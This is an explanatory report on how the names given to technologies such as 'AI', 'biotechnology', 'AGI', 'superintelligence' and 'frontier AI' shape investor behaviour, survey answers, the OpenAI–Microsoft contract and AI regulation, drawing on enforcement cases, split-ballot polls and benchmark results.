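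American regulators call false or exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first settlements over such claims. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000. Delphia had falsely said that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, then a listed company, had misled investors about a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people still had to help with most orders.

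The most serious accusation was against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. They alleged that he told investors AI was completing the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing it by hand. Farran reported in July 2026 that the SEC had since increased its enforcement.

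These cases show that regulators think claims about AI matter to investors, but they don't show how much of Nate's $42 million depended on the claim. They also concern specific statements about products. A company can legally take an AI name before it has any AI business, as long as it doesn't mislead investors about what it has, so these rules don't prevent most renaming.

### From share prices to research budgets

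A name should influence public research funders less than it influences shareholders. An investor who thinks an AI name is meaningless may still buy the shares, hoping to sell them to someone more enthusiastic, but a research council can't resell a grant. Councils also usually rely on reviewers who know the subject, whereas a few million dollars from excited traders was enough to move Allbirds' share price.

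A higher share price also doesn't bring a company money by itself, because the gain goes to existing shareholders. The company benefits only if it can then sell new shares or borrow more easily. Allbirds raised more money after its share price jumped, but its financiers may have had other reasons for providing it. Venture capital goes to the company itself, so the executives who thought a "nano" label would impress venture capitalists were describing something closer to a grant application.

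The stock-market studies therefore make it more plausible that a fashionable name attracts money to a research field, but they don't show how much. The 74% gain for internet names can't be used to predict how much more a ministry would spend on research with a better name. The effect on a budget might be much smaller but last longer. Shareholders can change their minds about a company on any trading day, while a research programme usually keeps its money until at least the next budget, by which time staff and laboratories depend on it.

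## Do people judge a technology differently when only its name changes?

Investors in a renamed company were often reacting to a new business plan as well as a new word. Survey researchers can isolate the effect of the word by asking randomly assigned groups the same question with only the name changed. In a few countries, changing the name has shifted answers about genetics by more than 20 percentage points. But replacing "global warming" with "climate change", one of the best-known changes of name, made almost no difference in Europe.

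### How big a gap is big enough?

Suppose a polling company asks 1,000 people whether they approve of a technology, using one name for a random 500 and another name for the rest. In the first half 50% approve, and in the second 45%. The two halves would probably have differed a little even if everyone had heard the same name, because chance decided who was in which half. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one such survey to the next:

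√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 500 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 points, so the true effect of the name could plausibly be anything from 11 points in favour of the first name to 1 point against it. If the name had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 5 points in either direction about 11% of the time.

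*Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) gives a margin of error of about 3 points for a poll of 1,000 people. That margin applies to a single percentage based on all 1,000, but it is easy to mistakenly apply it to a comparison between two halves of the sample. Each half has a margin of more than 4 points, and the gap between them combines both errors. With about 770 people in each half, a 5-point gap would be just large enough to distinguish from sampling error.

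Very large samples have the opposite problem. With 15,000 people in each half, a gap of just over 1 point would be statistically significant, though it might be too small to matter.

### "Biotechnology" and "genetic engineering"

The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, compared the names "biotechnology" and "genetic engineering" for 14 years, starting in 1991. That year, interviewers in 12 countries used "biotechnology" throughout a block of 13 questions for half of the respondents and "genetic engineering" for the other half, according to *Eurobarometer 35.1* (Reif and Melich, 2002).

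Marlier (1994) reports in *Biotechnology and genetic engineering* that where answers to the 1991 and 1993 surveys differed between the two names, people generally knew less about "genetic engineering" and thought worse of it. In 1993, more than half of those who heard "biotechnology" expected the technology to improve life over the next 20 years, compared with fewer than half of those who heard "genetic engineering" and 48% of all respondents. If the two groups were equal in size, the gap between them must have been at least 3 or 4 percentage points.

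Gaskell and colleagues report that the share of optimists was 8 percentage points higher for "biotechnology" than for "genetic engineering" in 1999, 5 points higher in 2002 and 8 points higher in 2005, so the gap showed no lasting decline. The 2005 survey had 25,000 respondents, far too many for chance to explain an 8-point gap.

The gap in 2005 was more than 20 points in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Finland and Austria. Roughly 500 people heard each name in each country, so a gap that large is well beyond chance. In Spain, Italy and Malta, "biotechnology" had no such advantage. Translation could explain some of this variation, since interviewers did not use the English words everywhere.

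Gaskell and colleagues suggest that "bio" reminds people of healthy, natural things, while "engineering" suggests tampering. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. Some people may have understood "biotechnology" to include brewing or making medicines, and so judged a wider range of activities. The published gap is also based only on optimists. If more people answered "don't know" about the less familiar phrase, that phrase would have had fewer optimists even without more opponents.

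Other influences affected opinion more than the name did. With both names combined, the share of optimists fell from 50% in 1991 to 41% in 1999, then rose to 52% by 2005. The technology's intended use mattered even more. In 2005, about half of Europeans supported gene therapy, but only 27% supported genetically modified food.

The comparison of names ended after 2005. For the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, interviewers asked everyone about "biotechnology and genetic engineering". They also described two ways to make apples resistant to disease. Support was 55% for "cisgenic" apples, which receive genes only from apples or plants that can cross with them, and 33% for "transgenic" apples. These names were also new to most people. However, the interviewers had explained a real difference between the techniques, so the 22-point gap is not evidence about names.

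### "Global warming" and "climate change"

In 2002 the American political consultant Frank Luntz advised the Bush administration to say "climate change" because it was "less frightening" than "global warming". *Global warming vs. climate change frames* (Stefkovics and Zenovitz, 2023) compared the two phrases in an August and September 2021 telephone survey of about 30,000 people in 30 European countries. Higher scores in the table mean more belief, more worry or worse expected effects.

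| Question | Scale | Difference when interviewers said "climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it happening? | 1 to 4 | +0.06 |
| Do people cause it? | 0 to 5 | 0.00 |
| How worried are you? | 1 to 5 | +0.01 |
| How bad will its effects be? | 0 to 10 | −0.07 |

Luntz's advice implies that the term "climate change" should have reduced worry, but the difference in worry was no larger than chance would produce. People expected very slightly milder effects from "climate change", but a simpler statistical test did not confirm this difference.

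The clearest result, on whether the phenomenon is happening, comes from two questions that differed in more than the name. One group was asked whether the Earth's temperature had been increasing, and the other whether the world's climate was changing. A person could reasonably be surer of one than of the other.

Earlier American experiments had found larger effects. In 2011 Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues reported that, in a sample of 2,267 Americans, belief was 6.3 percentage points higher when the question said "climate change" instead of "global warming". The difference was 16.2 points among Republicans, and the name had no effect among everyone else. Two later studies found similar results. But a 2014 American survey found no difference in worry, and a 2020 study found no effect on belief in the United States, Britain or Australia.

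In the European survey, right-wing respondents were more sceptical than left-wing ones but generally reacted to the two names in the same way. Stefkovics and Zenovitz suggest that names may matter less once most people are concerned. Alternatively, American politicians may have given "global warming" a party association that it lacked in most of Europe. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it varied neither concern nor party associations.

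### Ten names for a decision system

A computer system that helps decide who gets a job or a loan could have many names. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten: "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "computer", "computer program", "decision support system", "machine learning", "robot", "sophisticated statistical model" and "technical system". They recruited participants online, most of them British.

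In the first study, 397 people each saw one name, with no description, and rated what it referred to. The name explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed and 36% of the variation in how easily people could picture it. It explained less of the variation in ratings of competence (18%), controllability and human-likeness (14% each) and complexity (11%). On five-point scales, "artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for competence, compared with 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model". It also seemed the most human-like of the ten names, though its score of 2.39 was below the middle of the scale.

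Some of these differences reflect what the words mean. A reader can picture a "computer" as the machine on their desk but has to guess what a "decision support system" is. Each participant saw only one name, so they had no reason to think all ten names referred to the same system.

The same people also judged whether the system would do 13 tasks better or worse than a human, and the name made no clear difference. On a five-point scale, every name's average was within 0.14 points of the average for "artificial intelligence". By comparison, people rated the systems 1.7 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suspect that comparing the systems with humans led people to treat all the names as meaning "not a human".

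The second study, with 622 participants, is a better test because everyone who read about a given task got the same description, apart from the system's name. In one task, the system evaluated an employee named Chris by analysing recordings of his calls with customers. In the other, it assigned Chris to check a machine part in a factory. Some participants read about a human manager instead. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, each based on 40 to 48 people.

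| Who or what decided | Fairness: evaluating calls | Trust: evaluating calls | Fairness: assigning work | Trust: assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
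| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated Chris's calls, people rated it about one point fairer if it was called a "sophisticated statistical model" rather than "artificial intelligence", and they trusted it more by a similar amount. They also rated "algorithm" higher than "artificial intelligence" on both measures, and "robot" higher on trust. But the name had no clear effect on a seven-question measure of procedural justice, which included bias and whether Chris could appeal.

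With such small groups, the margin of error on each of these differences is about 0.6 points. Langer and colleagues made 15 comparisons with "artificial intelligence" for this task, and five were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The two results for "sophisticated statistical model" are strong enough to take seriously, but those for "algorithm" and "robot" are much less certain. Some of the gain for "sophisticated statistical model" may also have come from the word "sophisticated", which is a compliment.

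No name was best in both settings. When the system only assigned work, "sophisticated statistical model" had the lowest scores in the table. The task again mattered more than the name, since the fairness rating for "artificial intelligence" was 2.6 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating calls.

The second study was partly a replication of a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who had used only the word "algorithm". Lee found no clear difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager in decisions about assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but found significantly less trust with the other four names. They conclude that a researcher's choice of word can decide whether a replication succeeds. That may be true, but "algorithm" was one of those four names, so the two studies got different results with the same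 word. Something else, perhaps only chance, must also have differed between them.

### Human-like descriptions of AI

Critics of AI vocabulary object to verbs as well as names. They worry that people who read that a program "thinks" or "decides" will overestimate what it can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026 (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

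Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The researchers had edited each set into two versions. Where one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether it is good for society.

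The human-like version had little or no effect. When results for the two kinds of system were combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which was about whether AI would match human teachers.

Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, which suggests that the method could detect a change of opinion. The result on society is more reliable, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading. They also tested only whether these readers' answers had changed, and did not compare them with those of people who had read the other articles. Even the articles about catastrophic risks did not clearly change views about losing control of AI. In Kahan and colleagues'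 nanotechnology experiment, too, the information changed while the name stayed the same.

Hou and colleagues tested the effect of descriptions, not the name of a field. Both versions of the language-model articles called the systems "large language models" and discussed them as AI, so any associations participants had with the name "artificial intelligence" were present in both groups. The experiment weakens the claim that a few human-like verbs quickly mislead readers, but it provides no evidence on whether the public would have thought differently about a field called "complex information processing". Hou and colleagues also point out that people encounter human-like descriptions repeatedly over years, which an experiment lasting under an hour cannot reproduce.

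### Testing "AGI" and "frontier AI"

None of these experiments compared the names that people now use in arguments about regulating AI, such as "AGI", "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any human), "frontier AI" (the most capable current general-purpose models) and "advanced AI". The closest evidence is Langer and colleagues' second study, which was about a system that evaluated or directed one worker.

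Comparing ordinary polls cannot show whether a name alone changes people's judgments. Suppose one poll finds 70% support for regulating "superintelligence" and another, six months later, finds 60% support for regulating "advanced AI". The polls may have reached different kinds of people, offered different answer choices or asked different questions beforehand. An accident or a new product may also have changed opinion in between. Any of these could easily produce a 10-point gap, and researchers cannot separate their effects from the effect of the name unless they randomly assign people to see one name or the other.

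A split-ballot experiment would solve that problem, but respondents could still take the two names to mean different things. "Superintelligence" refers to something that may not exist yet, while "advanced AI" could mean the chatbot on someone's phone. People who want stricter rules for superintelligence may be judging a more dangerous technology, not just reacting to a more alarming word.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving half of the people who see each name the same definition, for instance "AI systems that can do most office jobs as well as a person". If the gap disappeared among those who read the definition, the names probably worked by suggesting different systems. If it remained, the words themselves would seem to cause some of the alarm. Testing four names with and without the definition would require eight versions of the question. At the minimum of about 770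 people per version, the study would need more than 6,000 participants, and many more to detect effects smaller than 5 points.

### When does wording matter?

A name probably matters most when people know little about the subject, have little other information and make a single quick judgement. Almost everyone had heard of climate change by 2021, and people gave nearly identical answers under either of its two names. In 2005, when about a fifth of Europeans still had no opinion on whether biotechnology would improve their lives, answers differed by 8 points depending on which of its two names was used.

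Familiarity can't fully explain the gap between the names, which grew from 5 points in 2002 to 8 in 2005 even though Europeans knew more about biotechnology by then. People may learn more about a subject and still dislike one of its names, especially if they have heard that name mainly in arguments about food.

The evidence on information is more indirect. Langer and colleagues gave participants only a few sentences about the system. They suggest, but did not test, that the name's effect would weaken if people also learned, for example, that the system had been right 95% of the time. Their results on quick judgements are also open to interpretation. The name affected answers to the single questions on fairness and trust but not to the seven questions on justice, perhaps because its effects on the separate answers cancelled out. It may also be because the justice questions covered specific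 matters, such as the right to appeal, that people cannot infer from a name.

A name should have the most influence in situations like that of a shopper who sees "bioengineered" on a packet or a voter answering one question about "superintelligence" by telephone. Neither Langer and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues measured whether people then acted differently. Legislators who spend months on a bill read definitions, hear from lobbyists and have their wording challenged, so these experiments give little reason to expect that a name alone would change their decision.

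## What has the term AGI done to money and debate?

Two groups coined "artificial general intelligence" independently, and the term had little effect until the second group built a community around it. It now names a goal of some of the world's most valuable companies. Until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also included the term, and a finding that AGI existed could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. That contract is the clearest case of the word itself affecting money. In other cases, the word's effect is hard to separate from that of the promise of a machine that can do almost anything a person can.

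### A term invented twice

In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared a paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, for a nanotechnology conference run by the Foresight Institute. He argued that "assembler-based nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence" had implications far beyond the Pentagon's plans for future wars. He used "artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that could rival the human brain and replace people in almost any industrial or military operation.

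The second invention was a reaction to the wider use of the name "AI", which people were applying to chess programs and spam filters by about 2000, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). In 2001 some researchers who still wanted to build machines with the full range of human abilities planned a book together and needed a title. They considered "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence". Then Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" on their mailing list, and the group settled on it in 2002. Around 2005 Gubrud appeared in one of their online discussions and said that he had used the term first, which they checked and confirmed.

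In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the book, recalls that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. The new name, AGI, let people with that goal find each other, much as McCarthy had wanted "artificial intelligence" to make clear what his summer project was about. It also set their goal apart from everything else called AI, as "molecular manufacturing" did for Drexler's idea.

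Almost no one noticed the term AGI in the eight years after Gubrud used it. It spread after Legg and Goertzel's group used it for a book and, from 2006, a series of meetings. The group's organising seems to have mattered more than the term itself, though it might have been harder to organise under the name "AI", which also covered spam filters.

Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI was founded in 2015. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The earlier researchers had cared mainly about the breadth of a machine's abilities, but OpenAI's definition is based on how well the machine does paid work, which is easier to explain to an investor.

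### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reports that the company said the model likely marked the onset of AGI. The title quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who ended the press briefing with those words. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

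OpenAI's own definition of AGI requires a system to be highly autonomous and to do better than people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office processes, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks. How long it can work alone depends on how much failure an employer will accept. Huxiu reports about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Much valuable work is also physical. The published results therefore suggest that Astra does not meet the definition.

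*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris, rates a system's performance separately from its generality, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is "emerging AGI" if it does about as well as an unskilled person, and "competent AGI" if it at least equals the median skilled adult at most of the tasks. The next two levels are set at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the last requires outperforming everyone. The paper put ChatGPT at the "emerging" level in 2023, so Astra must be at least at that level.

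Whether Astra is "competent" is harder to decide. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which a player must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. In one version, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize recruited those players from the general public and tested only one kind of game, while Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults on most tasks.

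*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. It tests ten parts of human cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, a gap that would limit an otherwise perfect model to 90%.

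Hendrycks and colleagues have published no score for Astra. But according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, so it very probably falls short of their standard. Brockman would not accept this reason. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he calls it a detail whether a system remembers things in its trained connections or by writing notes. Hendrycks and colleagues treat aids such as notes as workarounds that hide a missing ability.

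The same disagreement affects ARC Prize's results. Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, which is the better measure of the model itself. It scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own software also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, which is the better measure of the product a customer would use.

People who accept the same test results can combine them differently. Hendrycks and colleagues use an ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines several kinds of average, some of which penalise weaknesses heavily. With a geometric mean, for example, a single zero makes the whole score zero. GPT-5 scores about 24% on the paper's combined measure, compared with 58% on an ordinary average of the version of the scores it uses.

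| Definition | What it requires | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | Doing better than people, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Not shown, and probably not |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | A chosen level of performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes for "emerging", arguable for "competent" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Full marks on ten parts of human cognition | Very probably not |
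| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | ARC Prize does not claim so |
| Forrester (2025) | Learning, collaborating and building tools, in four stages | Yes, at the first stage |

Forrester, a consultancy, deserves some credit for publishing its criteria a year before Astra came out. But its first stage requires only that a system act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd use of the word "general". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Depending on the definition, AGI arrived years ago, arrived in September 2026 or has not arrived.

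### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Disagreement over what AGI means is awkward in a contract that uses the term. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the first of several investments, and got a licence to its technology. The licence and the other commercial terms did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had built it. OpenAI presented this as a way to keep such a powerful technology under its non-profit parent's control.

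The clause therefore reduced the potential return on Microsoft's investment, because OpenAI's largest investor would have no right to AGI if OpenAI achieved its stated goal of building it. Microsoft may have thought AGI was a long way off, or that the products OpenAI could build before then were worth the investment. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had since agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for the earliest investors. This test does not measure cognition, but accountants could partly assess whether it had been met.

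In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement as part of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional business. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and included AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would still have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.

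OpenAI and Microsoft removed the remaining AGI triggers from their deal on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) does not mention AGI in its announcement but says the payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone.

| | Until October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 | Since April 27, 2026 |
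|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Excludes AGI | Until 2032, including AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | AGI falls outside the commercial terms | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

If OpenAI had released Astra under the October 2025 terms and declared it AGI, the panel would have had to choose among definitions like those in the previous table, and a large stream of payments would have depended on its choice. The term had given OpenAI bargaining power, but nobody could predict when it would take effect, so both companies had an obvious interest in a fixed date instead.

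Four months after the clause disappeared, Brockman announced the AGI era. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can use freely. The timing fits that reading, since the same remark in March could have started a dispute with Microsoft. But Astra was also the most capable model OpenAI had released, and Brockman might have said the same about it under the old contract.

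### Does the term direct capital and shield companies?

Musser writes that the term AGI has "steered trillions of dollars in investment". In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves suggests how it could do so. Ordinary hype promises results soon, so people notice when they fail to arrive. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise and investors can keep believing it. If a technology has no definite use, its promoters can also change the promise after a disappointment, which they couldn't do with a product like insulin that either controls blood sugar or doesn't.

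Belsunces Gonçalves also thinks this protects companies from regulation. If AGI will decide humanity's future, and only a few firms understand it, those firms can claim that they should oversee it and that ordinary lawmaking is too slow.

The argument that the term AGI attracts money has two weaknesses. First, it relies on statements by people who promote AGI, which show what investors were told but not why they invested. When OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025, it also had hundreds of millions of users, which would have attracted investors whatever term it used. Second, Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and avoids it. Anthropic promises something very similar, so the promise seems to matter more than the term, and banning the term would probably not change investment much.

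Safe Superintelligence, a company named after its goal, is a better case for the critic. It reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, without a product. But one of its founders was Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and investors may have invested because of him.

Some of the promises have also become easier to check since Belsunces Gonçalves wrote. Earlier leading models scored about 1% on ARC Prize's games, so Astra's results are real progress toward broader ability, whatever one calls it. The claim that nobody can verify the promise is more convincing when applied to the predicted economic and social transformation.

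### Should researchers give the term up?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that, whatever investors' motives, the term makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. People who use it appear to agree on a goal but may want quite different things. A vague goal also makes bad science easier, because almost any result can count as progress and no result can refute a claim of progress. And since "general" tools are supposed to be useful for everything, developers can put off deciding what a tool is for and whom it might harm.

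Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that fashion and incentives can commit a field to the wrong goal. Their example is the long neglect of deep learning while industry invested in expert systems. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and that people from more disciplines and communities help choose them.

One reply is that researchers can define the term better. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the lack of a concrete definition obscures how far current AI is from human cognition, and that a score broken down into ten parts shows where the gaps are. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves don't accuse *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, of creating a false consensus, because it discusses the disagreements openly. They also accept that people can work productively with contested ideas such as privacy and fairness.

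But precision doesn't make a definition the right one. Giving memory the same weight as mathematics is a judgement about what matters, and so is OpenAI's choice of economic value. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that such choices look more technical than they are. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI and even harder to measure. Their advice to name specific goals is much more useful, and researchers could follow it without giving up the term AGI.

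Other defenders of the term care more about preparation than research. They think AGI is a real prospect, and that governments and institutions will have too little time to respond if they wait until it is undeniable. Forrester tells companies to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model" and see whether their plans change. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, argues that schools can't wait for an agreed definition, because AI could make schools' assumptions obsolete without meeting any philosopher's standard for AGI.

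Bauschard's argument supports early preparation, but it also suggests that people can prepare without the term AGI. A school needs to know whether AI can write its pupils' essays, and a ministry of labour needs to know which jobs AI can do. Neither has to decide whether the system is AGI. The term is probably most useful for getting people to think about several such changes at once. It would make a poor legal threshold for the same reason it made a poor contractual one. Somebody would have to declare that a system had crossed it, and those affected would dispute the declaration.

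### "Powerful AI" and "superintelligence"

Some company leaders have moved away from the term. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei called AGI imprecise and burdened with "sci-fi baggage and hype", and said he preferred "powerful AI". He described it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. Anthropic used the phrase in advice to the US government in March 2025, predicting that such systems could emerge by late 2026 or early 2027. The system Amodei described is more capable than AGI under several of the definitions above, although "powerful AI" sounds more modest.

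Others adopted a bolder term, "superintelligence". In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company now knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence. Meta named a new division Meta Superintelligence Labs that June, and Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted everyone to have a "personal superintelligence". Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025, soon after the revised agreement with OpenAI freed it to pursue AGI on its own. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, spoke of "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced systems that stay under human control and serve people.

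The companies gave different reasons for the change, but it benefited all of them. Once many people think AGI is close or already here, it no longer works well as a distant goal that justifies more spending and attracts researchers. Superintelligence is still ahead, so it can serve that purpose. But the companies did not always keep the terms apart. In October 2025, Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that OpenAI was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence". *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that shortly before Astra's release, Altman called AGI an extremely vague term and came close to dismissing it as irrelevant marketing.

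The term "superintelligence" has also affected what people mean by "AGI". Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Forrester makes the same complaint about Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry who had objected that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus's own standard, chosen with Miles Brundage, requires a system to complete eight of ten difficult tasks. Forrester thinks several of them require superintelligence. If so, people disagree about whether AGI has arrived partly because they mean different things by the term.

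Opponents of the technology took up the companies' new word, "superintelligence", which Meta had used to recruit researchers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In October 2025 it published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. To support its case, the institute noted in the preamble that leading companies had made superintelligence their stated goal.

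The newer wording makes it easier to build a coalition. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can sign a statement against superintelligence without wanting to give anything up, whereas the 2023 letter asked for a halt to the next generation of ordinary products. This may help explain why the 2025 statement drew signatures from people as different as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, though concern about AI had also grown by then.

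It is less clear what a government would have to forbid. A developer can't be sure before training a system whether it will outperform people at nearly everything, and by the time tests show that it does, the system the signatories fear already exists. Supporters can answer that a statement only has to set the aim and legislators can then write measurable limits. The 2023 wording was more concrete because it referred to a particular model, but developers soon passed that model, and "more powerful" was still open to interpretation.

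By late 2026, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This counts against the claim that companies use such words only to avoid restrictions. But Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that firms that see themselves as guardians of the technology would be expected to seek an agreement among themselves. Altman and Brockman's proposal also differs greatly from that of the 2025 signatories, though both use the word "superintelligence". The signatories want development to stop until the public approves, while Altman and Brockman want it to continue in stages.

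Microsoft uses terms other than "AGI" in its own proposals. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) raises the possibility of legal limits on "the most dangerous AI capabilities" and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced frontier models. Several legislatures have already adopted the word "frontier". A government can test whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network without first deciding whether that model is AGI, though people will still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough to restrict.

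## Which systems does "frontier AI" put under the law?

California and New York regulate "frontier models", which both states define mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. In ordinary use the phrase means the most advanced models of the day. These meanings no longer match: in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the field, fell below California's threshold. The European Union regulates similar models under another name and sets its threshold ten times lower.

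### How "frontier" became a policy term

People were already calling powerful AI models "frontier AI" in 2018, according to Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024). The phrase entered policy debates in July 2023, when Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They used it for highly capable models whose abilities might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences for developers. Some of the group worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others for universities and policy institutes.

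Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. It defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excluded every model the four companies were then selling. The British government's papers for its AI summit at Bletchley Park that November used a broader definition, covering models that "match or exceed" the best current ones.

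These definitions can cover different models. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but is a year behind the leaders would count as frontier AI for Anderljung and colleagues but not for the British government. The reverse is true of a harmless model that led every test. In 2023, few had to choose between the definitions, because people expected the most capable models to be the most dangerous too.

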